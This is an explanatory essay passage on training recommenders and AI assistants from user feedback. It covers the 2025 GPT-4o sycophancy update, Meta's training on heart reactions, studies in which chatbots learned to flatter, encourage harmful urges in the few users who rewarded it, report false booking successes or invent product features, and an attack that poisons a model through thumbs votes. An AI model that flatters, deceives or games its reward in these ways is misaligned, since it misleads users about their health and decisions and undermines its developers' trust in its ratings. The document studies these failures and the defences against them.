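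A correct warning may also be too trivial to act on. In 2009, Google's engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the faults were real, but a significant fraction weren't important enough to fix.

Some rejected warnings are both correct and important, so the reason for a rejection matters. One analyser at Google warned programmers when they gave a text-formatting command more values than it could insert. The command recognised only one kind of placeholder, and programmers were using others. About once a week, someone pressed "Not useful" and reported that the warning was wrong, although it was right every time. The reports stopped after the team rewrote the message to say which placeholder the command accepted.

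A system that learned only from the clicks would have shown this warning less often. The team could fix it because "Not useful" also lets engineers file a report with an explanation. They do so after 10% to 60% of clicks, depending on the analyser. For one analyser, 75% of the reports came from engineers who had misunderstood the wording. These explanations reach someone who can improve the warning, whereas the people behind a source in a feed usually don't learn why readers dismissed it.

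Google also stopped letting individual engineers hide results. One analyser, intended for the language C++, was wrongly checking code in another language, Objective-C. Programmers who worked in Objective-C had hidden all of its warnings, so the fault went unreported. After Google removed that option, the programmers reported the fault and Google fixed it for everyone.

Under this system, a demoted source can recover. An analyser that checks documentation was on probation until its developer brought its rate below 10%. A new bug later caused a surge of "Not useful" clicks, and the developer used the click records and reports to find it. The correction took nine weeks to reach users.

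The rate is still a poor measure of correctness. It leaves out warnings that developers silently ignore, even though Google defines these as effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people sometimes click by accident or fix a problem without clicking anything. They claim only that the clicks are a good signal of annoyance. Google hasn't published how many correct warnings it lost by disabling analysers.

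Checking every warning would be a lot of work, even in software. An Amazon paper, *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, explains that companies usually measure how often a warning leads to a code change, because they lack a verified list of real faults.

### How much applies to a feed

Doctors and programmers are trained to judge the warnings they get, and they may have to answer for ignoring one. Readers of a health feed usually have neither the training nor the responsibility, so their dismissals should be weaker evidence about accuracy. Alerts are also correct much less often than a good publisher's items. Only 15 of the 355 alerts overridden in Seoul were correct, but 38 of the 40 items the reader dismissed from source A were. A filter that is fairly safe for bad alerts could therefore badly harm a good source.

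The reasons for rejection differ too. A doctor may find an allergy alert irritating, but it is rarely about her. The medical studies therefore provide little evidence of how often people reject correct information because it is unwelcome.

When a hospital suppresses an alert, nothing replaces it, whereas a feed shows another item instead. In the example of the two health sources, most of the harm came from the wrong items that replaced source A. But missing one article is usually less serious than missing a drug allergy warning, and the reader may find the same information elsewhere.

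The method of checking applies to recommender systems better than the numbers do. A platform could pay clinicians to check a random sample of the health items that people dismiss. A sample of 300 would be enough to estimate the share of correct items to within about six percentage points. The clinicians would also have to check a sample of accepted items, because otherwise the platform couldn't tell whether people were dismissing correct items more often than wrong ones.

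## How learning from acceptance favours flattery

A feed chooses among items that other people wrote, but an assistant built on a language model can write its own recommendations and keep changing them until people accept them. Training the assistant on acceptances and dismissals can make it sycophantic, even if nobody intends this. A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

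### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose that source A is a component of an assistant and writes its own health items. The assistant's designers reward it with a simple formula:

score = acceptances − dismissals

The reader with high blood pressure accepts 60 of A's 100 items and dismisses 40, so A scores 20. The assistant can improve on this in three ways:

- *Choosing a more agreeable source.* It shows her source B instead.
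- *Wording the same fact more gently.* "Skipping your tablets raises your risk of a stroke" becomes "Taking your tablets lowers your risk of a stroke".
- *Changing the content to please.* It drops the warning and says that most people with high blood pressure feel perfectly well.

In the earlier breakdown, 25 of A's items were correct but unwelcome, and she dismissed 22 of them. Suppose that these 25 are the items that contain A's warnings. She would dismiss only 12 if A worded the warnings gently, and 2 if A left them out. If an item omits a warning she needs, it no longer agrees with the best medical evidence, so it counts as wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

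| What the assistant does | Accepted | Dismissed | Score | Correct items out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows A's items unchanged | 60 | 40 | 20 | 95 |
| Shows B's items | 90 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Words A's warnings gently | 70 | 30 | 40 | 95 |
| Leaves A's warnings out | 80 | 20 | 60 | 70 |

Switching from source A to source B lowers accuracy because B happens to be less reliable, but another agreeable source might be as accurate as A. Gentler wording doesn't change accuracy. Only changing the content necessarily lowers accuracy, provided the original was correct and complete.

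The score doesn't measure accuracy. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, as it did for Cursor's suggestions, so an assistant that had only source A would learn to leave out the warnings, which scores 60, rather than reword them, which scores 40. Its designers would see acceptance rise from 60% to 80% and could easily conclude that A had become more useful.

The reader now accepts 23 items that should have warned her but don't, and reading a reassuring article might persuade her to skip her tablets. This could leave her worse off than when she accepted only 3 of the 25 warnings, because the ones she closed unread merely did her no good.

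### When a gentler tone changes the answer

Wording and content are harder to separate in a real model than in this example. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the style warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

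The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' across tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness.

Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem. Designers who want a gentle tone need to check separately that the model's answers are still accurate.

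### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift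 towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how small changes can have this effect. Suppose that the total reward is the main signal plus *w* times the thumbs signal:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if *w* = 0.3 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.01 | 1.15 |

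The flattering answer wins once *w* passes 0.4. Two changes that each slightly raise the relative weight of the ratings could look harmless when tested separately but together make the flattering answer win.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

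The trial was a poor check because OpenAI judged the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just taught the model to earn better ratings, so OpenAI couldn't tell from good ratings in the trial whether the model was giving better answers or flattering users.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its account is good evidence that user ratings contributed to the problem but weak evidence of how much. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release.

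### Training on "love" reactions at Meta

Meta has published an experiment that isolates the effect of a user signal. People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI the following week.

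They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in the reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
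| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. To gain those 280 hearts, Meta changed the style of all the other replies too.

The chatbot said "bye" more often because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The farewells didn't cause the hearts, but training rewarded them anyway. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

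Han and colleagues concluded that the training had mainly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, which by itself would only change its wording. But they also found that the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy. It also tended to penalise the chatbot for refusing requests that it should refuse. The helpfulness and safety rewards had to make up for these gaps, and the drop in helpfulness suggests that they did so only partly.

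### Learning whom to please

A system that knows something about its users can flatter only the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. A language model played the users and rated the replies of a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to be safe. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings. They tested four settings:

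| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Report a false success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
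| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In a later, more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did so, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice.

The result follows from how the ratings add up. Suppose that 98 users give a thumbs-up (+1) to good advice and a thumbs-down (−1) to harmful encouragement, and that 2 users do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns a total of 98 − 2 = 96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −96. Giving good advice to the 98 and encouragement to the 2 earns 100, the highest possible total. In that last case, a reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful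 ones (0.98⁵⁰).

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot's scores didn't differ from the original model's. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped reporting false successes and learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

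The study's weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows how such feedback affects training, but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues themselves call the setting with risky acts unrealistic.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for any that could distort a person's beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

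The comparison is only a correlation, and people may rate personal conversations generously regardless of the reply. But a thumbs-up given during a conversation can't reflect regret that comes later, and Sharma and colleagues also found that some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

### What agreeable advice does to people

Flattery would matter less if people enjoyed it and then ignored it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this at Stanford in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own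 lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who got the critical version, those who got the sycophantic one changed as follows:

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
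| Their own dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

Tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. A friendly reply that told people they were wrong had much the same effect as a blunt one, which supports the distinction between wording and content.

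These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison, which presented several points of view without taking sides. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

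The effects were smaller. At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and showed no loss of intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that they might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants didn't blame the other person in a conflict any more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot.

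Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that people make different decisions after flattery than after criticism. The evidence that flattery does more harm than a balanced answer is weaker, and three weeks may be too short to tell whether it does.

### How far users correct the system

Users don't reward every pleasing answer. They complain about mistakes, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Users often explain a complaint in their next message.

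*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two large collections of real conversations. In the 109 conversations labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. The AI had refused to help in less than 3% of the replies that drew complaints, so people were mostly objecting to poor answers.

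Praise was less trustworthy. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the AI for going along with requests it should have refused. Rewarding a model for whatever people praised could therefore teach it to comply with harmful requests, even without false feedback from organised attackers.

Liu and colleagues also tried using complaints to write better answers and then training a model on those answers. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy source of training data.

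Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disputed this in September 2026. They put deliberate errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, then asked a large and a small model to improve the answers, with or without feedback from a simulated user. They did the same with real complaints from users:

| Model and data | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
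|---|---|---|
| Large model, deliberate errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, deliberate errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

They argue that earlier studies undervalued feedback because they relied on AI judges to compare answers. When only the answer written with feedback fixed a real complaint, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

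The results for deliberate errors are convincing, although the model that inserted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback could describe each error exactly. The results for real complaints are less certain because the automatic check on whether an answer fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers. An AI filter also classified only 48% of the real complaints as ones that should change the answer for everyone. The rest reflected personal needs, such as a vegan version of a recipe.

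Both studies support learning from people's written objections, but neither suggests that people object to errors they don't notice. Leaving out source A's warnings would improve the score unless the reader dismissed the altered items at least as often as she dismissed the warnings, and to do that she would have to know what was missing.

Some people also prefer not to be flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot and 45.4% chose one of the others. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

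A large minority therefore resists flattery, but a company that trained one model for everyone on majority preference would still end up with a sycophantic model. Adapting the model to each person would spare those who dislike flattery and give more of it to those who like it, the pattern Williams and colleagues found in their simulation.

Removing live feedback wouldn't eliminate sycophancy either. The models trained on warm rewrites became more sycophantic without any user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer and supplies rewards during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes still gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a person's judgement. Researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from these later stages of training and how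 much from the text models first learn from.

Scores for sycophancy also go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where the online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. Those models date from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and companies have since released several generations, so the figures don't apply to the assistants people use in late 2026. A low score on a newer model would be only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that flatters 2% of its users can pass a test of its average behaviour.

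### Asking people days or weeks later

If immediate ratings reward flattery, a company could instead ask people later whether they are glad they followed the advice. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith discusses a proposal to train recommenders on what people would endorse "days or weeks later". Like ranking by stated preference, this uses people's answers instead of their behaviour, but the delay also gives them time to find out whether the advice was good.

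*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the idea on shopping assistants. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which products had it. The researchers trained one assistant on ratings made right after the conversation and another on ratings made after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. AI models supplied both sets of training ratings.

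They measured the real value of each customer's decision as follows:

- 0 if she bought nothing
- −1 if she bought a product without the feature she needed
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, if the product was suitable

A customer who paid £500 when a suitable product cost £400 would therefore score 0.8. The researchers then tried both assistants on 200 people:

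| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One of the two assistants had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and it often led people to buy the wrong product. At first, people could hardly tell the two assistants apart.

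The method works because the assistant can exaggerate to raise the customer's expectations, and with them her immediate rating, but it can't change a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what it said. Liang and colleagues argue that the benefit remains even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the assistant still gains nothing by misleading the customer.

This is the best evidence for delayed ratings, but people in the study learned the outcome within the same session, not weeks later. They also learned for certain whether the product met their needs, while advice about health or relationships rarely has such a clear result. If source A left out its warnings, the reader might feel well for years and sincerely endorse every article. If an assistant wrongly talked someone out of a purchase, that person might also never find out. People in the study who bought nothing received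 no further information.

People who reply to a later survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 60 of 100 people are glad they followed some advice and 40 regret it. If half of the satisfied people reply but only a fifth of those with regrets do, the company gets 30 favourable answers and 8 unfavourable ones, so approval appears to be 79% instead of 60%. The company could reduce this error by paying a random sample to answer and following up with those who had stopped using the assistant.

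Flattery may also influence the later answer. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more convinced that they were right, and someone who still believes that a week later will probably endorse the advice that supported her view. During the three-week study, people continued to rate the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. They rated each conversation as it ended, so the study didn't directly test delayed endorsement, but it gave no sign that the appeal of flattery wears off by itself. An assistant trained on later answers might also learn to send reminders of how well a decision had turned out.

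Long delays also slow training. At two hours or less per round, Cursor could retrain its code assistant at least 168 times in the two weeks that one round of delayed answers might take. By then, other events would also have affected the person's opinion, making it harder to tell how much one reply contributed. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a service, can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies.

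Companies already record continued use, but using it as a substitute can reward the wrong behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. Griffith gives the opposite case of a job site, where the best recommendation gets someone a job, so she stops visiting.

Griffith built such a recommender about twelve years ago, and argues that the main obstacle to the proposal is money. He says his system worked because the employers who paid for the site also wanted good matches, but its free recommendations cost the company thousands of dollars a day by drawing people away from the paid search page. This is one engineer's recollection, and he doesn't report whether people were later happy with their jobs. But his argument applies to any assistant whose company earns more when people use it more. If flattery brings people back, the company has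 a financial reason to give delayed answers little weight, however well it measures them.

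## Coordinated negative feedback against a source

People sometimes reject an item to keep others from seeing it, not just to avoid seeing it themselves. In a coordinated attack, many accounts send negative signals about a source so that the recommender shows it less to people who never objected to it. The accounts may belong to volunteers, paid workers, or one person whose software controls hundreds of them.

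Suppose source A has 10,000 readers and 1% of them, or 100 people, press "Not interested" on its latest item. Another 300 accounts then press the button as part of a campaign. The log now contains 400 rejections from 10,300 accounts, a rate of 3.9%. If the recommender uses that rate in everyone's feed, A looks nearly four times as unpopular as it is.

Small sources are easier targets. If A had only 200 readers, 20 hostile accounts would raise its rejection rate from 1% to 10%. The same 20 accounts would raise the larger source's rate only to 1.2%.

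### Telling a campaign from ordinary dislike

Many people can dislike a source independently, and they can produce the same total as a campaign. To tell the two apart, a platform needs to know more about the accounts and how they came across the source:

| Evidence | Independent dislike | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| How the accounts found the item | Mostly in their own feeds | Often through a search or a shared link |
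| Timing | Rejections rise and fall with exposure | A burst that exposure doesn't explain |
| Links between accounts | Few | Many opened together or reject the same targets |
| Reaction of randomly chosen readers | Also negative | Much as before |

Twitter was already using some of this evidence in 2018. Twitter's *Serving Healthy Conversation* mentions unconfirmed email addresses, one person opening several accounts at once, and connections to accounts that break the rules.

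The first three kinds of evidence can mislead. A newspaper that prints something offensive may get a sudden burst of sincere rejections from people who followed a link to it. Random readers are a better test, because attackers can't easily choose who is in the sample. If the platform showed A's item to 2,000 random readers, about 20 would reject it if the true rate were 1%, and about 78 if it were 3.9%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But a source with 200 readers is too small for this test.

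Some campaigns consist of real people who sincerely dislike the source and dismiss its items because somebody asked them to. A random sample of readers could show that others disagree with them, but not that they are insincere. The platform doesn't have to judge their sincerity if it applies their dismissals to their own feeds and gives those dismissals little weight in anyone else's.

The target of a campaign has much less evidence than the platform. *I Was Targeted by a Hostile Crypto Spambot Swarm* (Overton, 2025) describes dozens of accounts on X that replied to Overton's posts with praise for a supposed cryptocurrency trader, then immediately blocked Overton. His likes and reposts fell. Another target told him that the blocks were meant to make the algorithm demote him, and an expert on propaganda agreed. A blockchain specialist thought the swarm was more likely ordinary spam than a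 political attack. Overton admits that he can't prove the cause or the intent. Engagement varies from week to week, and he had no similar account untouched by the bots for comparison.

### Twitter's reputation score

The best-documented dispute about such attacks began when Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub on 31 March 2023. The next day, an Argentine developer posted a report there, writing, "The current implementation allows for coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse" (CyberScoop, *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*). *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Flaw Receives Official CVE Number* (Constantinescu, 2023) identifies him as Federico Andres Lois. Lois argued that coordinated unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports led to global penalties that were practically impossible to overcome (Vumetric,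 *Welcome to open source, Elon*, 2023).

The code included a component called Tweepcred, which X describes as a PageRank algorithm for calculating a user's reputation. PageRank, which Google originally developed to rank web pages, gives an account a high score if other accounts with high scores link to it. In its standard form, with follows as the links:

reputation = small constant + *d* × Σ (follower's reputation / number of accounts that follower follows)

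Here *d* is a fixed number below 1. This formula offers some protection against fake accounts. A new account with almost no reputation adds almost nothing to someone's reputation by following them, and unfollowing them takes away only what it added. Blocks, mutes and reports don't appear in the formula. ReversingLabs' *With Twitter source code in the wild, DevSecOps doubts surface* quotes the developer Steven Tey, who listed all three among the things that lower a Twitter reputation score. If he was right, Twitter must have added something to the standard method to include them.

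On the day of the report, a Twitter user called "el gato malo" made much the same complaint to Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, and suggested counting negative signals only from accounts with a blue check. Musk asked who was behind the botnets and offered a "million dollar bounty if convicted". Twitter replied to CyberScoop's request for comment with a poop emoji.

On 3 April the issue entered the CVE list, the nonprofit Mitre's public catalogue of software flaws, as CVE-2023-29218. Nobody has disclosed who submitted it. The entry classes the attack as a denial of service, which usually means making a computer system unavailable, though here the attacker lowers the target's reputation score. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a copy of the record at Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10, a high rating. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD)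 rated the attack as simple to carry out, with no special access needed.

On 2 June Mitre marked the record as disputed and added Twitter's reply. The company said that letting people unfollow, mute, block and report, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

### Flaw or design decision?

Twitter was right that negative feedback should affect ranking. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the large weight on predicted negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by training the algorithm to avoid what they didn't want. But Lois objected to hostile accounts lowering a target's reach among other people. Twitter's reply doesn't address that coordination, and an effect can be unsafe even if it is deliberate.

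Lois argues well that the design is flawed but gives little support for the size of the effect. Twitter didn't release its trained models or the data behind them, so outsiders couldn't run the system and measure how much an attack would reduce a target's reach. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) describes the flaw as "exploited in the wild in March and April 2023", but its references are the GitHub report, the code, a blog post and three tweets. In February 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record that lists exploitation as "none". The record's "disputed" tag marks a disagreement about whether this is a vulnerability, and doesn't mean that MITRE found Lois to be wrong.

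Sixteen months earlier, in December 2021, Twitter admitted that it had wrongly suspended accounts after a flood of "coordinated and malicious reports" against journalists and researchers of extremism, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up Suspending Accounts Under New Policy* (2021). The attackers had used a new rule that let people request the removal of photos of themselves. The case shows that organised groups send false complaints and that some of these complaints work, but it isn't evidence for the CVE record, because Twitter's moderators made the mistakes, not its ranking software. Someone whose reputation score falls may also never find out, unlike these victims, who knew they had been suspended and saw Twitter reverse its errors.

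The dispute is easier to judge once personal penalties are separated from shared ones. Twitter's code had both. The fading penalty for "Not interested" was personal and, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, didn't add up across users. A reputation score is the same for every viewer. In the example of source A and the 300 hostile accounts:

| | Personal penalty | Shared score |
|---|---|---|
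| Feeds that the 300 hostile accounts can change | 300 (their own) | All 10,300 |
| Affected readers who never objected to A | 0 | 9,900 |
| People protected if the 300 are honestly reporting a scam | 300 | Everyone |

The last row is the best argument for a shared score, because without one, people would have to discover every scam on their own. Twitter could reasonably let fraud complaints affect everybody, but that is a poor reason to do the same with mutes, which people often use on accounts that are only tiresome.

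A shared penalty can also outlast the campaign that caused it, because of the hot stove effect.

### What changed in X's 2026 design

X claims in the documentation for its 2026 code that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of its fixed rules. That would include a reputation score like Tweepcred, but one seems to remain. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital examined the reply-spam code in the August release and found a signal called "high_page_rank_v2". The name suggests that it derives from Tweepcred, though nothing in the code confirms this. In this part of the code, at least, the signal exempts high-reputation accounts from a spam label and doesn't lower the ranking of everyone else's posts.

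The main ranking formula uses predictions about each viewer individually, so a stranger's block can lower a post's score in someone else's feed only by influencing the model's training. That effect should be weaker for the target's usual readers, whose histories probably don't resemble the attackers'. X's new design therefore probably makes crude attacks less effective, but doesn't rule them out. Nobody seems to have published a test of how effective such a campaign could be.

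The same spam filter skips replies under posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It makes sense for X to focus on posts that many people see, but small accounts, which can be harmed by the fewest hostile signals, also get less protection from mass spam replies.

X has made some progress on recourse. In August 2026 it began testing a page called Under the Hood, where people can see labels that may limit the visibility of their account or posts. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least 10 times in the previous month. However, onyxdigital found that X's code can give a reply from an exempt account a ranking score of zero without adding a label, so nothing would appear on the page. A post can also rank low without a label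 because the model predicts that people will reject it.

European law has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post or otherwise restrict its visibility because they consider it illegal or against their rules. This duty probably doesn't cover a post that ranks low because many accounts dismissed similar posts.

### Poisoning a chatbot with votes

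When a company trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, some people's feedback can also affect everyone, because all users share one model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user with no special access could exploit this. They trained two small open models, mainly Zephyr, on ordinary feedback mixed with votes from a simulated attacker who rewarded false or unsafe answers.

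When 200 of the 2,000 examples were hostile, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. As with the models trained to be warm, results on a general test of knowledge hardly changed.

Adding more ordinary feedback gave little protection. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things. A large service can't assume that feedback from its millions of honest users will outweigh one attacker's.

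The attack was much less successful when the model had to write its own answers. The model produced insecure code in 60% of solutions, but it didn't repeat the false facts until half of 10,000 training examples were hostile, and then only 16% of the time. With another common training method, even the two-choice figure for the invented animal was 11%. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, whose owners may filter feedback before training. The study is good evidence that votes can change what a model treats as true as well as its tone, but it doesn't show that anyone has done this to a chatbot in public use.

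### Limits, track records and appeals

The simplest defence is to limit how much one account can contribute. This helps against the chatbot attack, in which one user casts hundreds of votes. If a company used at most five votes per account in each round of training, an attacker would need 20 accounts to get 100 votes into a round. A limit does little against the 300 accounts that each reject source A once.

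The platform can also make accounts more expensive. If it counted negative signals only from subscribers, as "el gato malo" proposed, and a subscription cost $8 a month, the campaign against A would cost $2,400. That would deter a bored individual but not a government or a company. The rule would also ignore complaints from everyone who doesn't subscribe, including most of the people with good reason to complain.

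Another approach gives more weight to people whose past judgements proved right. This works better for reports than for dismissals. A reviewer can check a report that an article is false, so the platform can discount reports from people who are usually wrong. But a dismissal makes no claim that could be right or wrong. If the platform instead judges people by how often their dismissals match the majority's, it will discount honest people with unusual opinions, and a large enough group of attackers can become the majority.

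Appeals can correct errors that the other defences miss if the target knows about the demotion and a reviewer can see which signals caused it. The reviewer shouldn't just restore the source's old rank, since people may really have lost interest in it. It would be fairer to remove the suspicious signals, recalculate the score and give the source some new exposure. Even then, a two-week appeal is of little use to a source whose news is out of date after two days.

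### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A platform can also refuse to act on feedback unless it comes from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if people with different views find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain the basic method. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm models it as:

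rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, then publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose that μ is 0.17, that two equal groups of raters have leanings of −1 and +1, and that nobody is especially lenient. These are simplified calculations for two notes:

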